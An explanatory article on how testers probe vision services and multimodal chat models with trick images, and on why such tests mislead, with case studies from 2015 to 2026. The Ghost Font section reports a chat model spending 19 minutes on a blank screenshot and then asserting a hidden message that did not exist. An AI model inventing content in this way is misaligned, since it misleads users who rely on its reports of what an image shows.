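# Trick images as tests of deployed vision services: how the practice works and what its results show

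## What a vision service does and how a trick-image test works

A vision API is a service that receives a picture over the internet and returns a machine's description of it. API stands for application programming interface, a set of commands that lets one program use another. Photo libraries use vision APIs to make pictures searchable, websites use them to catch nudity before it is published, and some apps use them to describe a scene to a blind user. Several large companies began selling such services in the 2010s, and outsiders have tested them ever since by sending in trick images and publishing the answers. A trick image is a picture that the tester expects people to read easily and the machine to get wrong. It might show a coin, a symbol, a fictional character, or a rocket so distant that it looks like a speck.

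Such a test takes a minute and needs no training. Interpreting the result is harder, because the tester can't see most of what happens between submitting the picture and getting the answer.

### Labelling services

The older kind of vision API is the labelling service, which returns a list of labels, usually with a score for each. Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition both work this way. The user's program sends a picture and specifies the type of analysis. A neural network, which is a program trained on a very large number of labelled pictures, runs on the vendor's machines. It computes how well the picture matches each label it has learned, and the service returns the labels with the highest scores. *DetectLabels*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, gives the example of a picture with a lighthouse, a rock and the sea, for which the service returns "lighthouse"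 at 98.5, "rock" at 79.2 and "sea" at 75.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Google Cloud uses a scale from 0 to 1, and its sample street photograph is labelled "street" (0.87), "snapshot" (0.85), "town" (0.85), "night" (0.80) and "alley" (0.71). The scores in a response do not add up to 1 or 100, because several labels can be correct for the same picture.

A labelling service can return only the labels in its label vocabulary, a fixed set provided by the vendor. Rekognition's vocabulary contains thousands of labels, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, and customers can request new ones. Microsoft likewise describes its Image Analysis service as sorting pictures into thousands of predefined categories. Even a vocabulary of this size may lack the name of a minor cartoon character, in which case the service cannot return that name when a tester submits the character's picture.

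The number beside a label is its confidence score, and vendors define it differently. AWS defines it as the probability that the label is correct. Microsoft calls it an estimate of the likelihood of a tag, while an older Microsoft page, *Characteristics and limitations for using Image Analysis*, equates it with the accuracy of the prediction. Google Cloud explains only the two ends of the scale, no confidence and very high confidence. If the score were a probability, about nine in ten of the labels a service returns with a score of 90 would be right. A user can check this only by collecting many answers, and nothing guarantees that it holds.

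In the AWS reference page's sample response for a picture of a tulip, "flower", "plant" and "tulip" all have a score of 99.0562. If these scores were probabilities, they would mean that the picture might show no plant but could not show any plant other than a tulip. More likely, the service gives the general labels the same score as the specific one. Developers have also found the scores confusing. In *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) examined questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow between 2012 and 2019, and found some asking what "score" meant and whether Google had published its full list of labels.

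Before the user sees anything, the service usually applies a threshold, a score below which it discards a label. Suppose that someone photographs a coin on a table and a labelling service produces this response (the labels and numbers are invented):

| Label | Score | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0.94 | shown | shown |
| Circle | 0.86 | shown | shown |
| Button | 0.71 | shown | hidden |
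| Coin | 0.52 | shown | hidden |

With the threshold at 0.5, the user sees all four labels, and the wrong one, "button", ranks above "coin". Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes both, leaving only "metal" and "circle". Microsoft describes this trade-off in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned labels that are correct, which rises here from three out of four to two out of two. Recall is the share of correct labels that the service returns. If "metal", "circle" and "coin" are the correct ones, recall falls from three out of three to two out of three. The model computes the same scores in both cases, but one tester could report that the service mistook a coin for a button, and another that it failed to recognize the coin.

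Testers may not know which threshold applies to their results. AWS lists Rekognition's default as 55 on its reference page but 50 in its FAQs, so a coin label that scored 52 would be returned only under the lower default. Google Cloud's service also returns at most ten labels unless the user requests more, so it would omit a correct label ranked eleventh.

### Multimodal chat models

The newer kind of vision API is the multimodal chat model, a language model that takes a picture with a question or instruction and replies in text, in anything from one word to several paragraphs. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Google's developer guide *Image understanding* lists captioning, classification and question answering among the tasks a single Gemini model can do, and suggests that customers may need fewer specialised models as a result.

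With no fixed list of labels, the model can name the coin's country and year, or get them wrong. Its reply normally carries no confidence score, so the tester has no threshold to adjust, and a doubtful guess can read just like a firm identification. The question also becomes part of the test. "What is this?" and "Is this a coin or a button?" are different tasks on the same photograph. In an example Anthropic gives programmers, Claude counts ten dogs in a photograph of nine, and the next step is to try again with a longer instruction to analyse every part of the picture before answering. Current models may count the dogs differently, but a report of the miscount that omits the wording of the question leaves out half of the input.

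The two kinds of service overlap. Microsoft's Image Analysis service writes short captions as well as tags, and Gemini can return the coordinates of objects. Chat models have not fully replaced labelling services. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, two of Rekognition's features closed to new customers on April 30, 2026, but the others, including label detection, stayed open. Microsoft will support existing customers of its Image Analysis API until September 25, 2028, after which calls to it will fail.

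### What the tester cannot see

With either kind of service, the tester sees the input and the output. Cummaudo and colleagues report that labelling services hide the training algorithm, the training data, the evaluation procedures and, often, any proper version information. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model was trained on a thousand images of coins like this one or on none.

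Vendors also process the picture before the model receives it, and the makers of chat models publish some details of how they do this. In a photograph 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, a distant rocket might be 40 pixels long. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide current in November 2026, Claude models from version 4.7 onward would receive a copy 2,576 pixels wide, in which the rocket is about 27 pixels long. Other Claude models would receive a copy 1,456 pixels wide, in which it is about 15. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail for its GPT-6 Astra model. The default level keeps this photograph at full size, while the lowest shrinks it to fit a 512-pixel square, leaving the rocket about 5 pixels long. Someone who judges the model's answer while viewing the original on a large screen may therefore see a much better picture than the model received.

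According to the same documents, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes the model any metadata in a photograph file, such as where and when the photograph was taken. OpenAI's models also do not process the original file name, so calling a file "coin.jpg" gives the model no clue about what the image shows.

The model behind a service can also change without notice. Drift is a change over time in a service's answer to the same picture. AWS updates its label models frequently and includes a version number in each response, so a tester can at least record which model produced the answer. Google Cloud's sample response has no version field. *Requirements of API Documentation* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on how vendors document these services, argues that developers do not get adequate warning that results can vary and that the services evolve.

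### The steps of an informal test

The tester first chooses a picture, such as a worn coin on a patterned tablecloth, and decides what a person would call it. Most informal testers supply this answer themselves, but they already know what the object is because they put it there. A researcher would instead give a group of people the same pictures and questions under stated conditions, and use the group's score as the human baseline. Skipping this step does little harm with ordinary pictures, but it can mislead with odd ones, because some people may also fail to recognize a worn coin at an angle, particularly if they only glimpse it.

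Next the tester submits the picture, through a web page or a short program, and compares the response with the expected answer. This comparison often takes judgment. The label "metal" is accurate for a coin but too general to be useful. Rekognition adds the broader classes to which a label belongs, so in an example from AWS, a car also produces "vehicle" and "transportation", and a lenient marker could count any of the three as a success. A chat model may recognise the coin but get its country wrong, and it may give a different answer if the tester asks again. Researchers who repeat their questions sometimes report pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. This is more lenient than scoring a single try, and it measures whether the model can produce the right answer at all, not whether a user who asks once can rely on it.

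Finally, the tester publishes the result, often as a screenshot, which can easily leave out the threshold, model version, level of detail and number of attempts. Failures also make more interesting posts than successes.

### Kinds of trick image

Many trick images are atypical photographs, meaning unaltered photographs of something rare, oddly placed, oddly posed or very small in the frame, such as the distant rocket. Vendors warn about some of these cases. AWS advises, as a rule of thumb, that the smallest object in a picture should measure at least 5 percent of the picture's shorter side. In the photograph above, that is 108 pixels, and the rocket measures 40. OpenAI warns of trouble with rotated, panoramic and fisheye pictures, and Anthropic warns of mistakes on pictures that are rotated, of low quality or under 200 pixels in size.

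Ambiguous pictures, such as the well-known drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, work poorly in this kind of test because people disagree about what they show. There is no single right answer, so "rabbit" is not an error, but a tester can still learn something from whether a chat model mentions both readings.

A counterfactual image is a picture that someone has edited to make one familiar fact false, for example by giving a dog five legs. Anyone who counts the legs will get five, which is the correct answer. A model that answers "four" has given the usual number for dogs instead of the number in the picture.

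An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often found by computer search, that alters the machine's answer but not a person's. For example, a person still sees a coin in the altered photograph, and "coin" is still the correct answer, but the service now returns something else.

Only adversarial perturbations are adversarial in the strict sense, which requires that someone built the input to defeat a model. More loosely, the word covers any picture that fools a machine, and some researchers apply it even to unaltered photographs chosen because a model failed on them. The distinction affects what a test result means. A search for a perturbation may try thousands of small changes until one works, so a success is evidence of what a determined attacker could do. But an ordinary user with a phone might send the photograph of the rocket.

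### Why people test services this way

Vendors have made it easy to test a vision service with a picture. On Google Cloud's web page *Try the Cloud Vision API*, a visitor can drag a picture into a demonstration. Tabs show the objects, the labels and a rating for adult or violent content, and a button reveals the raw response. The stated requirements are a file of no more than 20 MB in a supported format and a browser that runs JavaScript. Chat models are even simpler to test, since a user can drop a picture into the chat window and type a question.

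People also had a reason to test the services themselves. Vendors measure accuracy on their own test pictures, and a customer's pictures, such as an archive of old coins, may be different. Microsoft cautions that its ready-made models might not meet a customer's needs and recommends that customers collect their own pictures, have people label them, and compare those labels with the model's output. AWS gives similar advice to users of its content-moderation service, which looks for content such as nudity and violence. But Microsoft recommends using an adequate sample of representative pictures, and trick images are unrepresentative by design.

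Suppose the service labels the coin on the tablecloth a button. It is unclear what, if anything, this one error shows, because it could have several causes. The model may be unable to recognise coins, or it may recognise most coins but fail on worn ones, or only on this one at this size against this pattern. "Coin" may also have scored just under a threshold that someone else set, and the same photograph may get the right label next month.

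## Case reports: hobbyists and journalists with a handful of pictures

On February 18, 2015, Bloomberg published an article by the reporter Jack Clark under the headline "Even the Smartest AI Can Mistake Zuckerberg for a Cardigan". Clark had given several labelling services the same few pictures, one of them of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and picked out the best and worst answers. Imagga, a company with a labelling service of its own, then ran Clark's pictures through its online demonstration. Imagga's *Some More Image Recognition Tests, Some More Great Results* (2015) sets the company's answers beside the best and worst from Clark's test:

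| Picture | Best answer | Worst answer | Imagga's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon | fat (Clarifai) | slug, churros (MetaMind) | food |
| Mark Zuckerberg | cloth, Zuckerberg (Orbeus) | cardigan (MetaMind) | business |
| Cat | cat (every service) | none | cat |
| Mountain | mountain (Orbeus) | vehicle, scene (IBM Watson) | mountain |
| Laptop | technology (Clarifai) | photo, object (IBM Watson) | keyboard |
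| Rocket | missile (MetaMind) | blue, plane (Orbeus) | rocket |

Imagga's post exists in two versions with different sets of pictures, so Clark may have used others as well. The version on the company's public blog, published on June 19, 2015 and last modified in February 2023, has only the first five pictures. The rocket appears in a copy on Imagga's development site. It is unclear when they diverged, but Imagga had no obvious reason to hide the rocket, which was one of its successes.

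The cat was the only picture that every service identified without trouble. The other answers are harder to grade than the headline suggests. "Photo" and "object" are accurate but useless labels for a photograph of a laptop, and the best answer any service gave for the bacon was "fat". The ranking of the services also changes from one picture to the next. MetaMind gave the worst answers for the bacon and Zuckerberg but the best for the rocket. Orbeus did best on Zuckerberg and the mountain and worst on the rocket. Imagga does well in the table, but it compared its own answers from June with its competitors' answers from February, and it knew what the pictures showed.

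### Choosing the pictures

In May 2015 Jordan Novet of the technology site VentureBeat chose pictures on nearly the opposite principle. Novet searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures that seemed to belong clearly to one of the 1,000 categories in the 2014 ImageNet competition, a contest between image-recognition programs. The test compared ImageIdentify, an image-recognition system that the software company Wolfram Research had just released, with CamFind, Clarifai, MetaMind, Orbeus and IBM's AlchemyAPI. The ten pictures in the article show a coffee mug, a mushroom, a spatula, a scoreboard, a German shepherd, a toucan, an Indian cobra, a strawberry, a wok and a shoe store.

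MetaMind, which had returned "slug" and "cardigan" three months earlier, got all ten right. For the dog it returned "German Shepherd, German Shepherd Dog, German Police Dog, Alsatian", which is ImageNet's full name for the category, including synonyms. MetaMind was therefore very probably using ImageNet's categories as its labels. Novet had chosen the pictures to fit those categories, which would have given MetaMind an advantage over services with different labels.

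Marking the other services' answers takes more judgment. Orbeus returned "animal" for the dog, the toucan and the cobra, which is correct but vague. Wolfram's ImageIdentify named specific species but got them wrong, returning "tufted puffin" for the toucan and "black-necked cobra" for the Indian cobra. AlchemyAPI returned "sport" for the scoreboard, the toucan and the shoe store, and no label for the wok. Novet called the exercise unscientific and concluded only that ImageIdentify was not bad, though less consistently accurate than MetaMind's system. The article presents the ten pictures as ten of the tests Novet ran, so it leaves out the results of the others.

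Imagga repeated this test too. It wrongly described the ten photographs as randomly selected. To its credit, the company published its failures. Its first label for the toucan was "volleyball", and none of its nine labels for the shoe store mentioned shoes or a shop. It also said it would like to see a fuller comparison on more representative pictures.

Clark and Novet had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. In July 2015, Paul Melcher, who had long worked in photo licensing, tried to avoid this in Kaptur's *visual content recognition a test drive*. He took six photographs from stock agencies and professional photographers and judged the services' answers against the keywords or descriptions that professionals had already attached to them. The article reports results for five of the six photographs, from Imagga, IBM Watson, Clarifai, Orbeus and Flickr.

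The keywords gave the test a standard that didn't depend on the tester, but people write stock keywords to help sell a picture. Those for a photograph of boys playing football include "warm", "Instagram" and "teamwork", which someone describing the scene might well leave out. The test still showed clear failures. No service identified the sport, and only Orbeus returned "grass", which filled half the frame, but it also returned "quilt", "towel" and "cake". Flickr made few mistakes because it sometimes returned only one or two tags, and Melcher suspected that the company filtered its results heavily to avoid embarrassment. If so, part of the difference between Orbeus and Flickr came from their thresholds for returning a tag.

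An exercise in *CS1674*, a computer science course at the University of Pittsburgh, asked students to try online demonstrations of object recognition, captioning and question answering. For each task, they had to find two pictures that produced a very good response and three that produced a really bad one, and then write a short essay on what computer vision could and could not do well. A student who followed these instructions would record failures for 60 percent of the pictures, however good the services were.

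### Counting the muffins

A sillier test is much better documented. Many conference talks on AI in the late 2010s used a meme by Karen Zack, a grid of photographs in which chihuahuas' faces look a lot like muffins. In September 2017 Mariya Yao of the AI publication TOPBOTS cut the grid into its 16 pictures and sent each one to six services: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft Computer Vision, IBM Watson, Clarifai and Cloudsight. Yao noted that Cloudsight combined software with human workers. It took about 14 seconds per picture on average, while Rekognition took less than one.

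Yao reported that Google's service ranked "muffin" first for six of the seven muffins and that no other service ranked it first for any. Three of Microsoft's captions described a muffin as a stuffed animal or a teddy bear. Yao put the complete output online as TOPBOTS's *chihuahua vs muffin* (2017), and a recount gives different figures. The grid has eight muffins, and Google ranked "muffin" first for seven of them. Rekognition gave "muffin" its top score for six, tied with "bread", "dessert" and "food". The output lists tied labels alphabetically, which puts "bread" first. Rekognition therefore got six muffins right if a tie for first counts as correct, and none if only the first label listed counts.

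The output also contains two errors not mentioned in the article. Microsoft captioned a fourth muffin "a close up of an animal", and Clarifai labelled the same muffin "dog" with a score of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for "pastry". The programming site freeCodeCamp later reprinted a shorter version of the article that kept Yao's count of six out of seven.

The only confusion between the two was muffins mistaken for dogs. Every service identified all eight dogs as dogs. Google's single failure was on a muffin for which it returned only "snout" (0.62) and "dog breed group" (0.58). A threshold of 0.65 would have removed both labels and left an empty response. Cloudsight rejected the same picture as too blurry, which suggests that the poor quality of the image, a small crop from a meme, contributed to the error.

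Yao then tried some harder pictures. Given cupcakes decorated to look like terriers, Google scored "dog like mammal" at 0.89 and "cake" at 0.79, while Clarifai gave "food" 0.99 and "mammal" 0.96. The right scores for a cake made to look like a dog are hard to determine. In a photograph with both a chihuahua and a muffin, only IBM and Cloudsight reported any food. Cloudsight's description also identified the picture as a popular meme, which shows prior exposure to the meme, either by a person or by some part of the system.

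Yao writes that a human toddler beats deep learning at this game, but did not test any toddlers. Yao is otherwise careful, calling the comparison a toy problem, warning that Microsoft's results might be a quirk of these pictures, and saying that a real evaluation would need a defined purpose, suitable test pictures and a measure of success.

### Changing one thing at a time

A portrait, a rocket and a plate of bacon differ in so many ways that when a service fails on one and not another, the tester can guess why but can't check the guess. In 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes the blog AI Weirdness, found an equally informal way to learn more.

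Shane's first example was a landscape with no sheep in it, which Microsoft's vision API, part of its Azure cloud service, labelled "sheep". Shane zoomed in and checked every speck to make sure. The API made the same mistake with a second picture, taken where sheep were nearby but out of the frame, and, according to Shane, with every landscape of this type. Shane's explanation was that many of the training pictures labelled "sheep" also showed open green country, and that the network had learned to associate the word with the grass.

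If this is right, the label should also disappear when a sheep leaves the field. Shane had asked people on Twitter for photographs of sheep in unusual places, and the results fitted this prediction. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep on leashes or in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep in water as birds or even polar bears. Goats in trees were labelled as birds, or possibly giraffes.

Shane kept the animal and varied its surroundings, so the failures could help show whether the label depended on the setting. Shane did not see the service miss sheep in fields, as it would have if it were simply bad at recognising them, or report them in kitchens, as it would have if it were too ready to answer "sheep". If the label depended on the setting, that would explain why the service reported sheep that were not there and missed real ones.

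Shane's experiment was loosely controlled. The photographs came from different people and differed in much more than the setting. One group of sheep, which the software labelled as flowers, had been painted orange, so that picture tested a change of colour rather than of setting. Shane did not publish a count of the pictures tried or of the sheep that the software named correctly in odd places. A more serious problem is that most of the examples in the Twitter thread came from NeuralTalk2, a separate captioning program, so the service that reported sheep in empty fields was often not the one that missed them indoors.

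Microsoft's demonstration was open to anyone, so readers could try it themselves. Lexica (2018) shared Shane's post on the forum MetaFilter in *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?*, and a member there submitted a painting of Jesus holding a lamb to the demonstration. The service captioned it "a man talking on a cell phone". The member copied out the full response, including the confidence scores. The caption scored 0.467, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed it, but the separate tag "cellphone" scored 0.869 and would have passed.

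Developers, unlike outsiders, can check an explanation like Shane's against the training pictures. Stephen Wolfram, in *Wolfram Language Artificial Intelligence* (2015), described trying slightly unusual pictures on ImageIdentify while his company was building it. The system identified a picture of Indiana Jones, the film hero, as a hat. The team had mistakenly left human faces out of the training pictures. The system also called a piece of stonework a moped, and the team found that the only training pictures with that kind of stonework also had mopeds in them. Shane inferred the same sort of accidental link from the outside. Wolfram does not report retraining the system without the mopeds to see whether the error went away, which would have been a stronger check.

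A year after the sheep pictures, Shane helped start a test that varied only the angle of a drawing. Packt Hub (2019) traces it to a post of March 6, 2019, in which Shane showed that Google Cloud Vision labelled the rabbit-duck drawing a rabbit at one angle and a duck at another. The next day Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, published a more thorough version. Woolf wrote a program that rotated the drawing step by step and submitted each position to the service, then released the code and the result for every rotation.

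Since the drawing stayed the same, Woolf could be fairly sure that the rotation caused the change of label. It was less clear why rotation had this effect. Woolf suggested that Google might not have trained the model on enough rotated pictures, or that the ducks and rabbits in its training pictures tended to face particular ways, and the results fit both explanations.

The label depended on the drawing's angle. On Reddit, some readers objected that the drawing has no right answer, and one argued that finding both animals was a strength. Judging whether this was a defect would require knowing whether people's readings also shift as the drawing turns, and Woolf did not test people. A rotated photograph of an ordinary duck would avoid the problem, because the correct label is "duck" at every angle.

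The same difficulty affects inkblots, which Viégas and Wattenberg, two specialists in data visualisation, gave to four image-recognition systems. Splinter's *This is how 4 different computers responded to the inkblot test* compared the systems' styles (one abstract, another literal) but could not say which was correct. The reporter then submitted a photograph of a palm tree from Wikipedia, for which wrong answers could be identified. MetaMind returned a bee or a quill pen, both plainly wrong. ImageIdentify returned a beach, and Cloudsight a green coconut. Clarifai made ten guesses, among them "beach" and "tropical".

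### Ghost Font and the chat models

By 2026 testers had moved on to multimodal chat models, and some older tricks had stopped working. In 2013 the designer Sang Mun had released ZXX, a set of fonts that hid letters under noise and false marks to block text-recognition software while staying readable to people. Eric Lu, a developer and designer, gave a sample to ChatGPT 5.5 in its Instant mode, and the model read the words from a single prompt.

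Lu wanted a trick that still worked, and on July 11, 2026 announced Ghost Font as a font "that only humans can read". NDTV's *This 'Ghost Font' Can Only Be Read by Humans* (2026) reported that the post on X had more than 17 million views. Ghost Font is a short video rather than a font. The user types a few words, and the program draws them with dots on a background of similar dots. Popular Science's *This font uses an optical illusion to hide from AI* says the dots inside the letters move up the screen while the rest move down. Viewers can see the letters because they group dots that move together.

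The letters vanish when a viewer pauses the video, because in a still frame their dots look exactly like those of the background. Neither a person nor a machine can read the message from that frame alone. Each generated video also contains a decoy, a second message meant for programs that search for hidden text.

Mixfont's *Ghost Font*, Lu's own account on the company's website, describes tests with two kinds of input that measure different things. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a screenshot, worked on it for 19 minutes and then reported a message that did not exist. Nobody could have passed this as a reading test, because the screenshot contained nothing to read. The model's error was inventing a message instead of replying that there was no legible text.

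Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra received the video, which did contain the message. Both found the decoy but failed to read the real text. This is a better test, but Lu's post on X did not mention, as the website does, that the models struggled only until someone told them exactly what technique to look for.

According to Lu, current models usually split a video into frames and analyse them one at a time, which discards the motion. A model that can write and run programs can instead compare successive frames and calculate which way each part of the picture is moving, a method called optical flow. Several people soon showed that this was enough to read the hidden text. One user quoted by Financial Express' *What is the Ghost Font?* recovered the word with a short program that combined optical flow, averaging over time and ordinary text recognition. Another got GPT-5.6 Sol to read a message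 by telling it only which way the pixels were moving. A user on the forum Hacker News reported that an AI system had worked out a message through optical flow, and insisted that it was the text the user had typed and not the decoy.

The evidence suggests that leading chat models often failed to read Ghost Font without a hint, but the claim that only humans could read it was already too strong in the month it appeared. The Financial Express tried Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and none could read the text. But the newspaper did not give the versions or say whether it had uploaded a video or a still, and no model could have read the text from a still. Foley (2026), in *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, judged that the font worked "for now". Lu predicted that models able to process video directly would soon read it. These tests cover only the models of July 2026, so they do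 not show whether later ones can read the message without a hint.

It was even less certain how well people could read the font. Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* said people could read the moving dots almost instantly, but Lu's own page calls the text "pretty hard for humans to read". Popular Science found the videos dizzying and probably useless for people with visual disabilities. None of the three gives figures for how many people could read a message or how quickly.

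Mixfont soon followed with Decoy Font, which works as a still picture. In its sample, sharp outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and blurred shading underneath spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Machines are meant to read the first and people the second. The model receives both messages in a single image, and the trick was much less successful than Ghost Font. Within a week of Ghost Font's launch, *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI* (Dugnutt, 2026) reported that casual tests suggested Decoy Font did not work very well.

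Two of those tests appear in Hacker News' *Decoy Font*, a discussion in which users posted replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both replies gave the hidden words correctly, but one user had told the model that there was a hidden message, which is a large hint. The other reply named the product, so the model may have drawn on a description of the trick as well as on the picture. One person in the discussion could not really make out the hidden text until they read the comment that gave the answer.

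## Why an odd picture gets a wrong answer

Several unrelated faults can lead to the same wrong answer. If a service labels a distant rocket "bird", the picture may have been shrunk until the rocket was a smudge before the model received it, the service may have no label for rockets, or the label may have been based on the surrounding sky. A tester can often identify the fault by changing one thing at a time, but needs some idea of how each fault works to choose what to change.

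### A distant rocket: resizing

Services shrink large pictures because most image models accept them only up to a certain size. Suppose a phone takes a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, in which a rocket is 80 pixels long. Many image classifiers of the 2010s worked on square images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to that width leaves the rocket about 4.5 pixels long (80 × 224/4,000). At that size, a rocket, a bird and a speck of dust on the lens look much the same. Shrinking the photograph to a width of 1,568 pixels instead leaves the rocket about 31 pixels long, which is enough to show its shape.

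Anthropic limits the longer side of a picture to 1,568 pixels for Claude models older than version 4.7, but a second limit shrinks the rocket further. Claude processes a picture in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and these models accept at most 1,568 patches. A photograph of this shape reaches the patch limit first, so the model receives a copy 1,269 pixels wide. The rocket is then about 25 pixels long, small enough to fit inside one patch.

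The table applies the documented limits to the same photograph. OpenAI's limits date from October 2026 and Anthropic's from November.

| Model or service | Width of the copy | Length of the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a 224-pixel input | 224 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 | 10 |
| Google Cloud Vision, at the size Google recommends for labels | 640 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1, high or automatic detail | 1,024 | 20 |
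| Claude before version 4.7 | 1,269 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 1,830 | 37 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 | 80 |

At the models' automatic settings, the rocket in the image GPT-5.1 receives is a quarter as long as in the one GPT-6 Astra receives. If only GPT-6 Astra names the rocket, it may be better at recognising rockets, or it may just have received a better picture.

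Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* recommends 640 by 480 pixels for labelling and says that larger pictures may not improve accuracy much. This is reasonable for a photograph of a street, since labelling generally uses the whole picture. Google Cloud recommends 1,600 by 1,200 for face detection, where the target is smaller than the picture. A distant rocket also takes up only part of the picture, but a customer who wants it labelled would find the recommendation of 640 by 480.

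Google's Gemini models are harder to add to the table because Google's guide, *Media resolution*, gives the limit in tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input. Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 1,120 tokens for a picture by default, and between 280 and 2,240 at other settings. The guide doesn't give the number of pixels per token, so an outsider can't work out the rocket's length in pixels. Google also describes a scheme, apparently for older Gemini models, that cuts a large picture into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels. Its rough formula gives four tiles for this photograph, each covering an area of the original about 2,000 pixels across. If the service shrinks each area to fit its tile, the rocket would be about 31 pixels long, unless it fell across the edge of a tile.

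To check whether an object was too small, a tester can crop the picture around it and enlarge the crop. For the rocket, the tester can cut a 400-pixel-wide area from the original file, which keeps all 80 pixels, and enlarge it to three times its size. Enlarging adds no detail, but it spreads the rocket over more patches. It also keeps the crop well above 200 pixels, the size below which Anthropic warns of mistakes. OpenAI gives similar advice for small text, and its service does not enlarge small pictures automatically. If the answer changes to "rocket", size was at least part of the problem.

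Some chat models can now take this step themselves. In *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, Doshi (2026) explains that a model that takes in a picture at a single glance has to guess when it misses a detail such as a distant street sign. If developers switch on code execution, Gemini 3 Flash can write a short program to crop the picture and then examine the crop. Doshi, a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports a gain of 5 to 10 percent on most vision benchmarks. Two testers could therefore send the same photograph to the same model and get different answers because only one had let it zoom in.

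### A coin: missing labels and the level of detail

A large, sharp picture can still get a wrong answer if the right answer is not in the label vocabulary. Vendors' lists are often hard to find, but the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition are public, and many researchers have trained classifiers on them. The 2012 list, printed in full in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, includes more than a hundred dog breeds but no coins.

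| Word | In the list? | Related categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | yes | "Cardigan, Cardigan Welsh corgi" (a dog) |
| Missile | yes | "projectile, missile" |
| Rocket | no | "missile", "space shuttle" |
| Person | no | "scuba diver", "groom, bridegroom", "ballplayer, baseball player" |
| Coin | no | "piggy bank", "bottlecap" |

A classifier trained on this list must choose from it. It computes a raw score z for each category, then usually applies softmax, a formula that turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of category i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j.

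Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a man in a knitted top gets raw scores of 4 for "cardigan", 3 for "sweatshirt" and 2 for "suit". These contribute about 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4 to the sum. If the other 997 categories contribute 10 between them, the total is 92.1 and "cardigan" comes first with 59 percent. If a "person" category is added and gets a raw score of 6, it contributes about 403. "Person" then gets 81 percent and "cardigan" drops to 11, although the raw score for "cardigan" has not changed. The first answer was wrong because the classifier had no "person" category. A classifier with no "rocket" category can label a rocket "missile" for the same reason. Labelling services that score each label separately can avoid this error by returning nothing when no label fits.

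This may be why MetaMind returned "cardigan" for Mark Zuckerberg and "missile" for a rocket in the Bloomberg test. It seems to have used ImageNet's categories, judging by its answers in VentureBeat's later test. Both words are on ImageNet's list, as is "slug", one of its answers for the bacon. The link is uncertain because MetaMind also returned "churros" for the bacon, and that word is not on the 2012 list. The company may have added categories or changed its model between the two tests. The list has also changed. A 2011 version on ImageNet's site includes "cardigan" too, but also "canteen" and "cap opener", which are missing from the 2012 version.

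A classifier can also give a wrong answer when the right label is on its list. A page at the University of Tokyo shows sample results from an early classifier with a list of this kind. Its five guesses for a warplane were a limousine, a bullet train, a missile, a half-track and a cannon, although "warplane" was one of its categories. For a shovel, it guessed a horseshoe crab and four reptiles.

One way to rule out missing labels is to test only objects that are on the classifier's list of categories. *What Inception Net Doesn't See*, an informal test of an ImageNet classifier, takes this approach. It collects failures on upside-down cars, long balloons, surgical masks and bridegrooms in Pakistani dress, among others. The rule works for the bridegrooms, since "groom" is a category, but less well for sliced apples, which the classifier took for cucumbers or other fruit. The only apple on the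 list is "Granny Smith", so a slice of any other apple had no right answer.

A tester who expects one level of detail will also mark answers at other levels wrong, even though "metal", "money", "coin" and "a two-euro coin" may all describe the same object. VentureBeat's photograph of a coffee mug drew "coffee mug" from MetaMind, "cup" from Orbeus, "white ceramic mug" from CamFind, "coffee" from AlchemyAPI and "tea" from Wolfram's ImageIdentify. The last two describe the mug's likely contents, and whether they count as failures depends on whether the tester was asking about the object or the scene.

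Researchers' own answer keys have the same problem. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels and overlapping or ambiguous categories. ImageNet's 2012 category list has separate entries for "missile" and "projectile, missile", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades". A classifier could choose a reasonable label from one of these pairs and still be marked wrong.

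By 2022 Google Cloud was advertising "millions of predefined categories" for its Vision API. With that many categories, a missing label is unlikely to explain why the API fails on an ordinary coin, though it might explain why it can't name a rare one.

To check for this fault, the tester can submit an easy picture of the same kind of object, such as a shiny coin that fills the frame on a sheet of white paper. If the service returns "coin", the label exists and something in the original photograph caused the wrong answer. If several easy coins return only "metal" and "circle", even at the lowest threshold, the service probably has no such label. A chat model has no fixed list of labels, so the tester can keep the original picture and ask what kind of object it shows, then which country issued it. If the model gets only the country wrong, it has still recognised the object as a coin.

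### Reliance on the background

ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one label for the whole picture. The label "warplane" does not mark which pixels belong to the aircraft. If most of the warplanes in the training pictures are in the sky, sky is a useful clue, and training rewards the network for using it. Janelle Shane's tests with sheep suggested that a service had learned to link the word "sheep" to green fields in this way.

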